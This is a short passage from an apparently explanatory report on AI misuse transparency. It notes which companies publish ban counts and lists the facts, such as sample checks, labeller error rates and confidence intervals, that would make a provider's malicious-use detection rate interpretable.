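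Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers the company's very large platforms and its search engine. Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to publish counts for its AI services that are comparable to Anthropic's ban counts.

### What a detection rate needs beside it

A provider could make its detection rate interpretable by publishing a few more facts, most of which it would need to calculate the rate anyway:

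- The definition of malicious use, the unit, the service and the period.
- The total number of units, and how many of them the provider could not sample.
- The number of units flagged, and the results of checking a random sample of them.
- The results of checking a random sample of unflagged units.
- Who or what labelled the samples, and how often they mark benign units as malicious.
- The confidence interval for the detection rate.
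- Any change in the rules, detectors or labellers since the previous figure, with the rate for one period calculated both ways.
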